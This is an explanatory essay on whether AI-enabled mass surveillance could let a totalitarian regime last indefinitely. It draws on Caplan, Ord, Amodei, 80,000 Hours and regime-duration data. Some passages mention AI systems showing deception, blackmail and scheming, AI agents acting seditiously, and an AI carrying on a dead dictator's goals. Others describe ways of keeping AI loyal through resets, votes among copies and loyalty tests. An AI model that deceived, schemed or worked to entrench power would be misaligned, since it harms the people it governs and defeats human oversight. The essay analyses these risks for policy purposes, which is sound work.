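# AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance as a Catastrophic and Lock-in Risk

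## What the claim says and who makes it

Mass surveillance is the collection and analysis of information on a whole population, or a large part of it, without individual suspicion. Governments did this long before computers by using informers, opening letters and tapping telephones. People had to do the listening and reading, which limited how much surveillance a state could do. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of that work. Most objections to mass surveillance with AI concern privacy and free expression. Some writers also argue that a government that could watch everybody all the time could stop opposition before it formed, and might then stay in power for centuries or for good. They count AI mass surveillance, along with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, among the dangers to humanity's whole future, and want governments to prohibit it for that reason as well as for the harm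 it does to people's rights.

The claim breaks down into four steps:

1. AI makes it affordable to watch everyone.
2. Watching everyone prevents people from organising opposition.
3. A regime without organised opposition can last indefinitely.
4. A ban on AI mass surveillance would make such a regime less likely.

The step about cost is the easiest to accept. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian practices, says that states watched their citizens before AI existed, but that AI has sharply cut the money and labour needed to do so at scale. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an American example in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation that people hold in public, for instance on street corners, without violating the constitution. Sorting through so many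 recordings would have been hard in the past, but AI could transcribe and interpret them all, and piece together the attitudes and loyalties of many or most citizens.

Cheap surveillance matters to the argument only if it keeps people from organising. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, writes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that surveillance technology "could make it impossible to organise resistance". Amodei writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. The authorities could then act against a pocket of disloyalty before it grew. Amodei adds that no state, including China, watches people on that scale today. For such a list to prevent resistance, it would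 also have to be roughly accurate, and the fear of appearing on it would have to stop people from organising.

Making a regime permanent takes more than silencing its population. 80,000 Hours names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the succession problem, meaning that dictatorships tend to soften or fall when a ruler dies or leaves office. Surveillance of the population most directly counters resistance at home. For the other two, 80,000 Hours points to other uses of AI, from autonomous weapons to an AI system that keeps pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. Amodei likewise lists surveillance alongside autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic advice. In both accounts, surveillance is one of several tools that support a regime. This weakens the case for banning surveillance alone, because a regime with enough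 of the other tools might manage without it.

Whether a ban would help also depends on who would obey it, and a dictator who aims at permanent rule has little reason to. A ban is more likely to work where governments still accept limits on their power, and AI surveillance has reached such countries too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that AI surveillance was spreading under political systems ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Amodei wants democracies to prohibit using AI for domestic mass surveillance, whatever its benefits, and then to use that precedent to build an international taboo.

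### Totalitarianism and lock-in

An autocracy is a government that concentrates power in very few hands. Totalitarianism is autocracy that demands and enforces the submission of the whole population, in private as well as public life. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) takes a standard list of its features from the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy.

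Most dictatorships attempt less than this. Caplan classes China under Mao Zedong as totalitarian, but he considers it an authoritarian dictatorship after Mao's death, when Deng Xiaoping's reforms let people resume relatively normal lives. He also observes that authoritarian governments have historically lasted well, while the main totalitarian ones did not. This matters when interpreting studies of present-day surveillance, because a tool that helps an authoritarian government stay in office may not be enough to hold a totalitarian one together.

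Stable totalitarianism means a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. No totalitarian regime has lasted that long. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim dynasty had ruled North Korea for 76 years when 80,000 Hours made its count.

Lock-in is a wider term for any situation in which a set of rulers, institutions or values can no longer change, or is very unlikely to. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought finds the word hard to define in a useful way. It suggests that there is no way out, so it fits badly where people with power, such as a ruling family, could change society but prefer to keep it as it is. Forethought prefers to ask whether something that could easily have gone differently has effects that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and whether those effects change how good we should expect the distant future to be.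 The surveillance argument can meet this standard more easily, because it only has to show that a regime would probably last for a very long time, not that it would be unbreakable.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Caplan's chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume on dangers that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Totalitarianism has already done such damage once. Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

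An existential risk is more severe than a catastrophic one, and the usual definitions include two kinds of outcome. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers any outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A political regime could meet the second condition without causing extinction.

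In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord groups extinction with some outcomes that people would survive, because extinction would cut off everything humanity could still become and those outcomes could do the same. He sorts them by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or an unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, agrees that defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow, since people who study these risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that leave survivors.

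Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias further, according to how many of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises the division in its entry on dystopia:

- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, and it persists because no individual can leave it alone. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who refuses.
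- Most people want a desired dystopia, although it lacks most of what makes life valuable. Bostrom's example is a technologically brilliant society in which no one is conscious any longer.
- Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest.

The surveillance argument is that AI could let a few people go on imposing their will on everyone else in an enforced dystopia. George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar example of such a dystopia, and the entry gives North Korea as an arguable local case.

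Whether a world counts as a dystopia depends on what one values, as the entry points out. The word "existential" matters mainly to people who count the loss of a long future as a harm in itself. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may find the word out of place here and still think a surveillance dictatorship is one of the worst things that could happen to those people.

### Risk factors, world regimes and single countries

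In this scheme, surveillance is what Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Unlike a pandemic or a nuclear war, it does not kill people or end civilisations. The standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the fighting, but the war could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

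Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply this to AI surveillance. They write that its spread raises the probability of a lasting, repressive world autocracy, which makes surveillance a risk factor, and that if such a regime emerged and stabilised, that would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. They describe a causal path but do not estimate its probability, writing that the possibility exists "regardless of the actual probability". Caplan adds that a totalitarian regime can in turn be a risk factor for other disasters, because its subjects are afraid to report bad news.

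The severity of the outcome depends on how much of the world the regime controls. The EA Forum's entry on totalitarianism calls an unusually secure totalitarian regime a global catastrophic risk because of its scale, and an existential risk only if the regime could be both global and stable. 80,000 Hours calls the lesser case "one country is lost". In this case, a totalitarian government in one large country uses surveillance, AI and other technologies to entrench itself permanently. It could buy, copy or steal these technologies instead of inventing them. A substantial fraction of humanity would live under indefinite oppression, though much of humanity's future might survive elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks that control of a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

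Amodei also fears an intermediate case, in which several powers, each with its own advanced AI and none able to defeat the others, divide the world into autocratic blocs and repress their own populations. Caplan had considered the same arrangement, which is the setting of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and judged that it would also be more stable than twentieth-century totalitarianism. A permanent dystopia covering most of humanity therefore does not require a world government. The loss of a single country to such a regime would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, though not an existential one in the strict sense, and it would be much easier for a would-be tyrant to achieve.

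### The rights camp and the safety camp

People who want to restrict AI surveillance have different reasons. The rights camp opposes it mainly because of the harm it does now to privacy, equality, expression and assembly. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney, who belong to this camp, warn that the chilling effect of AI-powered surveillance will undermine the foundations of healthy democratic societies. They call for bans on facial recognition, limits on tracking people and keeping their data, and structural reforms to break up what they see as cartels of states and technology companies. Their case does not depend on surveillance helping dictatorships outlast their founders.

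The safety camp, which includes 80,000 Hours, is mainly concerned with catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours compares problems by how much working on them could improve the long-term future. It stresses that a stable totalitarian regime would end any hope of improvement, an outcome it calls as bad as extinction or worse, but it ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because several unlikely steps would have to occur first. Members of this camp can therefore accept the whole argument and still choose to work on another problem.

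Many people belong to both camps. Amodei most fears a totalitarian state from which people cannot escape, and he also supports new civil-liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and argues that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. Schneier compiled a reading list on existential risk in 2015, and *AI Governance*, a research agenda that Allan Dafoe wrote at the University of Oxford in 2018, refers readers to it. The two camps' literatures have overlapped less than their members have. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found that research on the present harms of AI rarely, if ever, discussed existential threats, and they wrote their paper partly to bridge that gap.

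### How the idea developed

The best-known image of the idea is the telescreen in Orwell's 1949 novel, a television set that also monitors the people in front of it. Researchers took up the question much later. Caplan previewed his chapter in October 2005, in Econlib's *What the Future*, where he asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. If it was luck, he reasoned, a future regime might learn from their mistakes and last.

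Later writers usually start from the economist Caplan's 2008 chapter, which set out the idea of stable totalitarianism, but the chapter contradicts many of them on surveillance. Caplan granted that something like the telescreen would make it easier to root out dissent, but thought it "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because he believed the danger to such regimes came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worried instead about technologies that might solve the succession problem, such as brain scans and life extension.

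Ten years later Dafoe gave surveillance a larger part. He listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, ahead of great-power war and AI systems that humans fail to align with their values. He named lie detection, autonomous weapons and "ubiquitous physical sensors and digital footprints" among the things that could make it possible. He also thought democracies could slide into totalitarianism as power moved from the public to its leaders. He made these points in two sentences of his introduction, as reasons to do research rather than results of it. Ord's 2020 book then supplied the category of unrecoverable dystopia, which allowed later writers to classify such a regime as an existential risk.

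The argument spread more widely in 2025 and 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and lie detection among the mechanisms of value lock-in, on the grounds that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters. In an academic article on catastrophic harm from AI, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) repeats Ord's example of a permanent dictatorship. Amodei's essay then brought the argument into the general press. On 28 January 2026, Euronews reported his warning about surveillance under the headline *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says*.

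These endorsements are not independent. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks both Amodei and Ord for their help, so the agreement of the three counts for less than it would if each had reached the idea alone. There is also little specialised work behind the endorsements. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work on the problem, knew of nobody who focused entirely on it.

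## How AI surveillance could remove the causes that ended past totalitarian regimes

Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. In extracts from his chapter published by Econlib (2005), he writes that if they were short-lived by nature, totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk. He has few cases to judge from. Military defeat ended Hitler's rule in its thirteenth year. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China relaxed after Mao. Whether AI surveillance could prevent similar changes in a future regime depends on what caused these ones.

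### Softer successors and freer neighbours

Caplan (2010) puts most weight on succession. He thinks the Soviet Union fell because the generation of Mikhail Gorbachev, its last leader, would not kill on Stalin's scale. He argues that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, beginning with active dissidents, and kept power. Caplan rejects the view that corruption brought down the regime, because he thinks it was most stable in the 1930s, when its leaders behaved worst.

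In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, from a Bet On It series on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan explains why heirs tend to be milder. He argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top. Once the regime is secure, a party career attracts cautious opportunists instead, and after two generations they vastly outnumber the believers. Caplan sees Gorbachev as one of these opportunists, who started reforms without realising how dangerous they were and then could have saved the regime only by mass murder. He also expects hereditary dictators to be the most likely to give up power peacefully, since nobody selects them for ruthlessness. North Korea, where power has twice passed from father to son, does not fit this prediction well.

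Heirs also lose faith because they can see how other countries live. In the Econlib extracts, Caplan says that a totalitarian state that shares the world with free ones must let its future leaders learn about them or fall dangerously far behind, but this knowledge demoralises the leaders. In an interview on the EA Forum, he adds that ordinary people who find out that life is better abroad may try to leave. He therefore fears any move towards a world government, because it would leave no freer neighbours to compare with.

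This account fits the Soviet Union well, but other communist regimes faced the same free neighbours and survived. Dimitrov's *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* counts ten regimes in Eastern Europe and Mongolia that collapsed between 1989 and 1991, and five that did not: China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba. The book stresses that the survivors adapted their institutions. The ten collapses are not independent tests of any theory, because most of the Eastern European regimes depended on Moscow. China is also not a clear case of totalitarian survival, because by Caplan's own classification it stopped being totalitarian after Mao.

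North Korea comes closest to what Caplan fears. He says in the EA Forum interview that its rulers have cut out almost all external pressure and that their nuclear arsenal might make the regime nearly immortal. They did most of this before modern AI existed. A closed border, nuclear weapons and a ruthless ruling family have so far been enough to keep a totalitarian regime in power for more than seven decades, so a regime doesn't need AI surveillance to last that long. The argument for treating AI surveillance as a lock-in risk has to be that it would let regimes last in less unusual circumstances, or for much longer.

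### What surveillance can do about each cause

Surveillance does not bear equally on external competition, internal resistance and succession, the three causes of collapse that 80,000 Hours lists.

80,000 Hours cites Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, the Japanese Empire and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge as regimes ended by external competition; all four lost wars. Domestic surveillance does not stop a foreign army, so removing this threat would require a large military advantage, which 80,000 Hours thinks much better AI might provide. The regime could then conquer its rivals or threaten them into obedience. After that, surveillance would help it detect anyone, at home or abroad, who was developing technology that could challenge it.

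Surveillance could do more to counter the example of freer neighbours. It could identify people who read foreign news or plan to emigrate. But the regime would still face Caplan's dilemma, because its scientists, generals and future leaders would have to study its rivals to keep up with them.

Surveillance should help a regime most against internal resistance. Before joining a protest, people have good reason to find out who else will come, because a lone protester goes to prison while a crowd of a million may bring down a government. They have to talk to each other to find out, and police who can follow those conversations can arrest the organisers while there are still only a few. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes this as anticipatory repression, in which surveillance data feeds predictive policing. Once people know that the police work this way, many will stop asking each other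 whether they plan to protest.

Technology also helps people organise. Ord, quoted in an earlier version of 80,000 Hours' profile, points to the internet and encrypted messages as new tools for rebellion. He thinks the balance could stay level or even shift towards freedom, but sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control. Encryption protects a message in transit, but Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to break into the computers at either end. If he is right, the state could read the message on the sender's phone.

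It is less clear how much a regime gains by preventing resistance. 80,000 Hours names no regime that fell to resistance alone, and according to the earlier version of its profile, Caplan attributed the end of past regimes to foreign armies or succession problems. If popular resistance has rarely brought down a totalitarian government by itself, a tool that mainly stops such resistance removes a minor threat.

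Resistance and succession are connected, however, as Caplan's account of Gorbachev shows. Gorbachev's reluctance to kill mattered because by then only killing would have kept the party in power. A leader with good enough surveillance might never reach that point, since the police could quietly arrest a few hundred organisers years earlier. That would take much less ruthlessness than Stalin had. Caplan himself writes that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to retain power, and that the rest served to remake human behaviour. Surveillance could therefore help a regime survive a mild successor, which is a reason to doubt his view that it would add little to a regime's life. Surveillance would not help, though, if the successor chose to loosen control, as Gorbachev did.

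To solve the succession problem, the regime would have to watch its own elite. Caplan worries about officials who have secretly stopped believing, and recording conversations would not expose an official who kept quiet for 30 years. 80,000 Hours suggests that better lie detection, based on machine learning or brain imaging, could help a regime screen out or dismiss anyone who was not a true believer. Amodei suggests that AI could identify people who have never voiced their disagreement, which would have the same effect. If either became possible, surveillance would address the part of the succession problem that Caplan thought it could not.

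Officials with sincere beliefs can still fight each other for power. In a discussion of Orwell on Econlib, Caplan says the novelist grossly underrated conflict between factions inside the party, which Caplan would expect to destabilise most totalitarian regimes. Surveillance would help whichever faction controlled it and give the others a strong reason to seize it.

80,000 Hours imagines an AI system that controls all of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources and continues to pursue a dictator's goals after his death, removing the need for a human successor. The dictator could order it to make many copies of itself and use error-correcting software to keep its goals from drifting. Surveillance would supply the AI with information, but the AI's control of weapons and institutions would allow it to replace an heir.

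### How AI replaces watchers and enforcers

States have long had microphones, but they needed people to listen to them. Suppose that everyone in a country of 100 million spends an hour a day talking within range of a microphone. With two people to a conversation, that makes 50 million hours of speech a day. If each listener worked eight hours a day, the state would need more than six million of them to hear it all, and they would still have to write reports and compare them.

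If a government recorded every public conversation, as in Amodei's example, AI could analyze the recordings. Speech recognition turns them into searchable text. A search for the word "protest" would miss people who use a code word and flag many who are only discussing the news. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to judge what the speakers probably mean. Software can then link each remark to a person, and to that person's messages, movements and friends. A remark that means little alone may mean more alongside 50 others. The result is a list of names short enough for a few officials to read.

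The state would still need the recordings. Amodei writes that it could build recording devices or take over existing ones, and most people already carry a phone with a microphone.

This saves money, but it also removes people who could obstruct the surveillance. Each of those six million listeners could warn a friend, lose a file or work slowly. Amodei argues that current autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He writes that AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits.

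80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that anyone who leads a large undertaking has to convince the people working on it that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. A leader who used AI workers instead would not have to convince anyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, argues that automating police forces, intelligence services and armies would weaken a check on governments. A government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or badly hurt the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The paper argues that automation would also weaken the threat of mass protest, because a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down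 before it put any pressure on the government.

However, surveillance systems automate only monitoring, not enforcement. Without autonomous weapons, a regime that could identify every dissident would still need people to arrest them and soldiers to fire on any crowd that gathered. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust, and that autonomous weapons would undermine this kind of resistance.

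A regime could use AI to watch its soldiers. On LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, the post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* notes that researchers model coups as coordination games, in which each officer's best move depends on what the others will do. An officer who wants to join a coup has to sound out colleagues first, and surveillance makes that very dangerous. AI surveillance on its own should therefore be better at preventing plots than at stopping a soldier who is ordered to fire on a crowd and decides on the spot to refuse.

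The same reasoning applies to democracies. Amodei points out that their safeguards normally stop military and intelligence agencies from turning against their own population. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the army for domestic law enforcement. He fears that a government could get around such safeguards with AI tools because they need so few operators. An illegal programme that needs 20 employees is less likely to produce a whistleblower than one that needs thousands.

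All of this assumes that the AI does what its operators want. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it will not, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. On this view, autonomous AI agents can break the law and act seditiously, and a regime cannot punish them as it punishes people. Even the LessWrong post, which assumes reliably obedient AI, describes that assumption as "a tall ask". Amodei's essay also supports the objection. He describes AI systems as unpredictable and difficult to control, and lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours researchers have seen. Unless training improves, this is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI would remove the limits human officials set.

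The objection is weaker for surveillance than for other uses of AI. A program that transcribes and scores calls has little opportunity to act against the regime, which could check samples of its work. An AI that commanded an army or governed after a dictator's death would have far more opportunity to do so. A dictator might therefore trust AI with surveillance long before trusting it with military command or government.

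*Algorithmic A-Legality* also predicts that automation will leave authoritarian governments with more redundant and disaffected citizens. That would give the surveillance system more people to watch. But citizens whose labour nobody needs cannot put much pressure on a government by striking, and 80,000 Hours worries that governments would have less economic reason to look after them.

### Nuclear weapons, countermeasures and rival blocs

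Amodei considers two objections to his fears about AI-enabled autocracy. Both mainly concern one country's power over others.

Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country that tries to conquer others with AI. Powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons still worked, a government might hesitate to use them against a swarm of drones, and the attacker might count on that. He also thinks a country might be able to take over others with surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating a clear moment to retaliate.

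He presents these as possibilities and concedes that deterrence may keep working. His suggestion about surveillance and propaganda is the most relevant here, but he does not explain how a foreign power that knew what a population thinks would come to govern it. Local police, courts and soldiers would still have to change sides or lose control.

Nuclear deterrence does not protect people from their own government. A regime that represses only its own people gives other states no occasion to threaten a nuclear strike, and if it has nuclear weapons, it can deter them from intervening at all. Caplan makes the same point about North Korea. Nuclear weapons probably increase the risk that a single country falls under permanent tyranny, because they protect the regime from foreign armies, which ended several earlier totalitarian regimes.

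The other objection is that people will develop countermeasures, such as drones that fight drones, better cyberdefence and ways to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that these will work only for those who have comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power. He worries that this balance may not hold, because each generation of AI can help build the next and a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up.

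This argument is reasonable for states if progress does compound in that way, but it is less convincing if applied to every defence. People have long used encryption to keep secrets from governments with far more computing power. This kind of defence does not require an equally capable AI, but it does require a secure device, which is why Amodei's prediction that the most powerful AI could break into any computer is so important to his case. He reasons that even if cyberattack has no natural advantage over defence, others could not protect themselves against a country with the best AI in the world.

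The autocratic blocs that Amodei fears would still be possible even with an equal balance between states, because their populations would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. Surveillance matters most in this version of his argument, since the regime does not need to defeat anyone abroad.

It is uncertain whether populations would lack powerful AI. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which commercial competition stays strong and consumers can use ever smarter models, which could even out differences in capability. That seems plausible in a country with competing AI companies and courts that protect their customers. But an autocracy could decide who may use the data centres on its territory and record what those users ask.

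The blocs might also be unstable. Under Caplan's theory, they would be most stable if all of them were totalitarian and closed, because no ruler's heirs would then have a freer country to look at. One prosperous free state would bring the old dilemma back. The blocs would also have to avoid destroying each other. In Orwell's novel, the superpowers drop some atomic bombs and then stop because a few more would end organised society. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, Caplan calls this truce probably the least plausible part of the scenario, since it needs leaders reckless enough to start a nuclear war and careful enough to stop in time. If he is right, a world of hostile totalitarian blocs might end in war long before it became permanent, and closer surveillance of citizens would not prevent that.

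### Is surveillance the decisive tool?

A regime with AI surveillance but none of the other tools would be much better protected against organised opposition. It would still have a mortal leader, foreign rivals and human soldiers who might refuse orders, so surveillance alone is not enough for the permanence that 80,000 Hours describes.

A regime with autonomous weapons and little surveillance could defeat any open revolt, but it would not know who was planning the next one and might have to rule by massacre. An AI governing on a dead dictator's behalf would also need information about the people it governed. Most proposed routes to a permanent regime need surveillance at some point, though some writers on the concentration of power do not treat it as central. 80,000 Hours names three forces that could give a few people extreme power: AI-enabled power grabs, economic forces, and interference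 with people's ability to understand events and coordinate. Surveillance could assist with all three, but 80,000 Hours does not list it as a separate force.

A better reason to single out surveillance is that it is available sooner. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that most of the drones used in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. An AI that could govern a country for a dead dictator is even further off. But he also noted that China had already deployed AI surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A government can therefore acquire surveillance while it still depends on human soldiers and officials, and use it against people who would object to replacing them with AI.

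## Whether such a regime could become permanent

Most autocracies do not last long. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counted 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, lasted a median of only 8. In any given year about 13% of military regimes fell, compared with about 2% of monarchies, though the figure for monarchies is based on very few cases.

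These numbers depend on what counts as a regime. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, about which group supplies the leaders and who can influence policy, so it continues when one insider replaces another and ends when a different group takes power. Iran has been autocratic without a break since 1925, but their data count the monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979 as separate regimes. More than half of all regime breakdowns led to another autocracy. Data sets that count unbroken autocratic rule, whoever is in charge, give medians of 23 or 28 years, so a population can live under dictatorship for much longer than any one dictatorship lasts. But the life of a regime may overstate the length of totalitarian rule, because a ruling party can stay in office while loosening its control, as China's did after Mao.

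There have been too few totalitarian regimes to support statistics on how long they last. The Nazi regime lasted 12 years, and North Korea's has lasted 76. 80,000 Hours gives 79 years for the Soviet Union, but the time from the 1917 revolution to 1991 is about 74. North Korea's record doesn't prove that a totalitarian regime can be unusually durable, because chance could explain it. The median of 14 years across all 280 regimes corresponds to an annual collapse rate of about 4.8%. If every regime had faced that rate, about six would have lasted at least 76 years.

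### What a constant collapse rate implies

If a regime has the same probability *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the historical rates and to the two rates that would give a regime even odds of lasting a century or a millennium.

| Annual collapse rate | What it corresponds to | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
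| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | Military regimes | About 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 4.8% | A median life of 14 years | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 2% | Monarchies | 13% | 1.7 in a billion |
| 0.69% | Even odds of a century | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.07% | Even odds of a millennium | 93% | 50% |

To have even odds of lasting a century, a regime would need a collapse rate about three times lower than that of monarchies, the most durable type in the data. The rate would need to be about 29 times lower for a millennium and about 29,000 times lower for a million years.

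Assuming a constant rate hides differences between regimes. If 99 of every 100 regimes have a 2% chance of ending each year and one has a 0.01% chance, the average is still 1.98%, and 65 years of records could hardly reveal the exception. Yet the chance that a randomly chosen regime lasts 1,000 years is about 0.9%, compared with 1.7 in a billion if every regime faced the 2% rate. Nearly all of that 0.9% comes from the exceptional regime. Historical averages are therefore weak evidence that a very stable regime is impossible, though they are better evidence that such regimes have been rare.

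Collapse rates also change over time. Democracy Digest reports an analysis by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and two of the researchers behind the data set, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, which found that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then. If those figures are medians, the annual collapse rate fell from about 6.7% to 2.7%. The figures don't establish whether digital repression caused the fall. Even the new rate is about 40 times too high for a dictatorship to have a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

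### Storing goals and keeping AI loyal to them

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that the collapse rate could fall almost to zero once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They define AGI as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and they do not assume superintelligence.

Finnveden and colleagues are mainly concerned with value lock-in, where "values" means the goals that guide whoever holds power. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This definition covers both a dictator's ideology that outlives the dictator and a permanent commitment to human rights. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

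For its values to last, an institution must first preserve a record of them. Constitutions and scriptures preserve words for centuries, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, which could be digital emulations of human brains or AI systems that had questioned the institution's founders at length about what they wanted. Later AI systems could then consult the stored minds about new cases.

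Digital storage also lets a system correct errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being damaged between two checks, independently of the others. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. The system rewrites the damaged copies after each check, so errors do not accumulate. Calculations can be protected in a similar way if several machines perform each step and the system passes on the most common answer. This increases the number of operations from *w* to roughly *w* log *w*, which is still practical for very large calculations. Because a fire or an earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, the institution would keep copies in many parts of the world.

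Perfect storage does not stop values from changing, because an AI that governs a country has to keep learning about the world. If its goals are bound up with its other beliefs, as human goals seem to be, new experience could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- **Resets.** The institution regularly returns its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it starts a fresh copy of the original and tells it only what it needs to know.
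- **Majority votes.** Many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question. Some of them hear the evidence in a different order, which shows whether the answer depends on how someone presented the case.
- **Supervision.** Copies that have learned less check the work of copies that have learned more, and test their loyalty in simulated crises.

Forethought compares the reset to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

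Voting among copies of the AI removes only random drift. If the same argument persuades every copy, they will all vote for the change. Supervisors who have not heard the argument might notice that something has gone wrong, and the institution could then permanently keep its systems away from that argument. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress, so that its AI never encountered a situation the founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift in practice, but concede that they cannot rule out every source of it. They are less sure of this part of their argument than of the parts about storage and outside threats.

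### What a dominant institution would have to watch

An institution with stable goals could still be destroyed from outside. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters carry an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An AI-run institution should have better odds, because the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and AI systems could run on nuclear power.

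Human opponents are the other threat. Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest. Loyal AI systems run its army, its administration and its supply of energy and goods, so people cannot bring it down by refusing to work. They would have to attack it or build a rival, and the institution could prevent this by assigning an AI to watch each person all the time.

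Using an AI with computing power comparable to a human brain to monitor each person would have been impossibly expensive in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues put the cost of renting that much computing power at about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year per person. For eight billion people, that is $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But they cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Two decades at the slower pace would bring the cost down to about $2,400 a year per person. Prices may fall more slowly as current chip designs approach physical limits, but AGI might speed up the decline and make the world much richer.

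Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It would have to stop people from acquiring enough weapons to threaten it, building a rival institution, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It would have much less reason than past dictatorships to control ideas, because no idea could turn its AI soldiers and officials against it. The exceptions they consider are ideas that might corrupt the AI systems and technologies that might threaten the institution.

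A dominant institution that did not depend on human soldiers and workers could become permanent with less of the surveillance that most people fear, because it would have less reason to find out who disagreed with it. It could let people complain freely, provided it knew what was happening in laboratories, data centres and launch sites. It might still have to monitor the whole population if small groups could build dangerous weapons at home, but people's opinions of the government would matter only as clues to who was building them.

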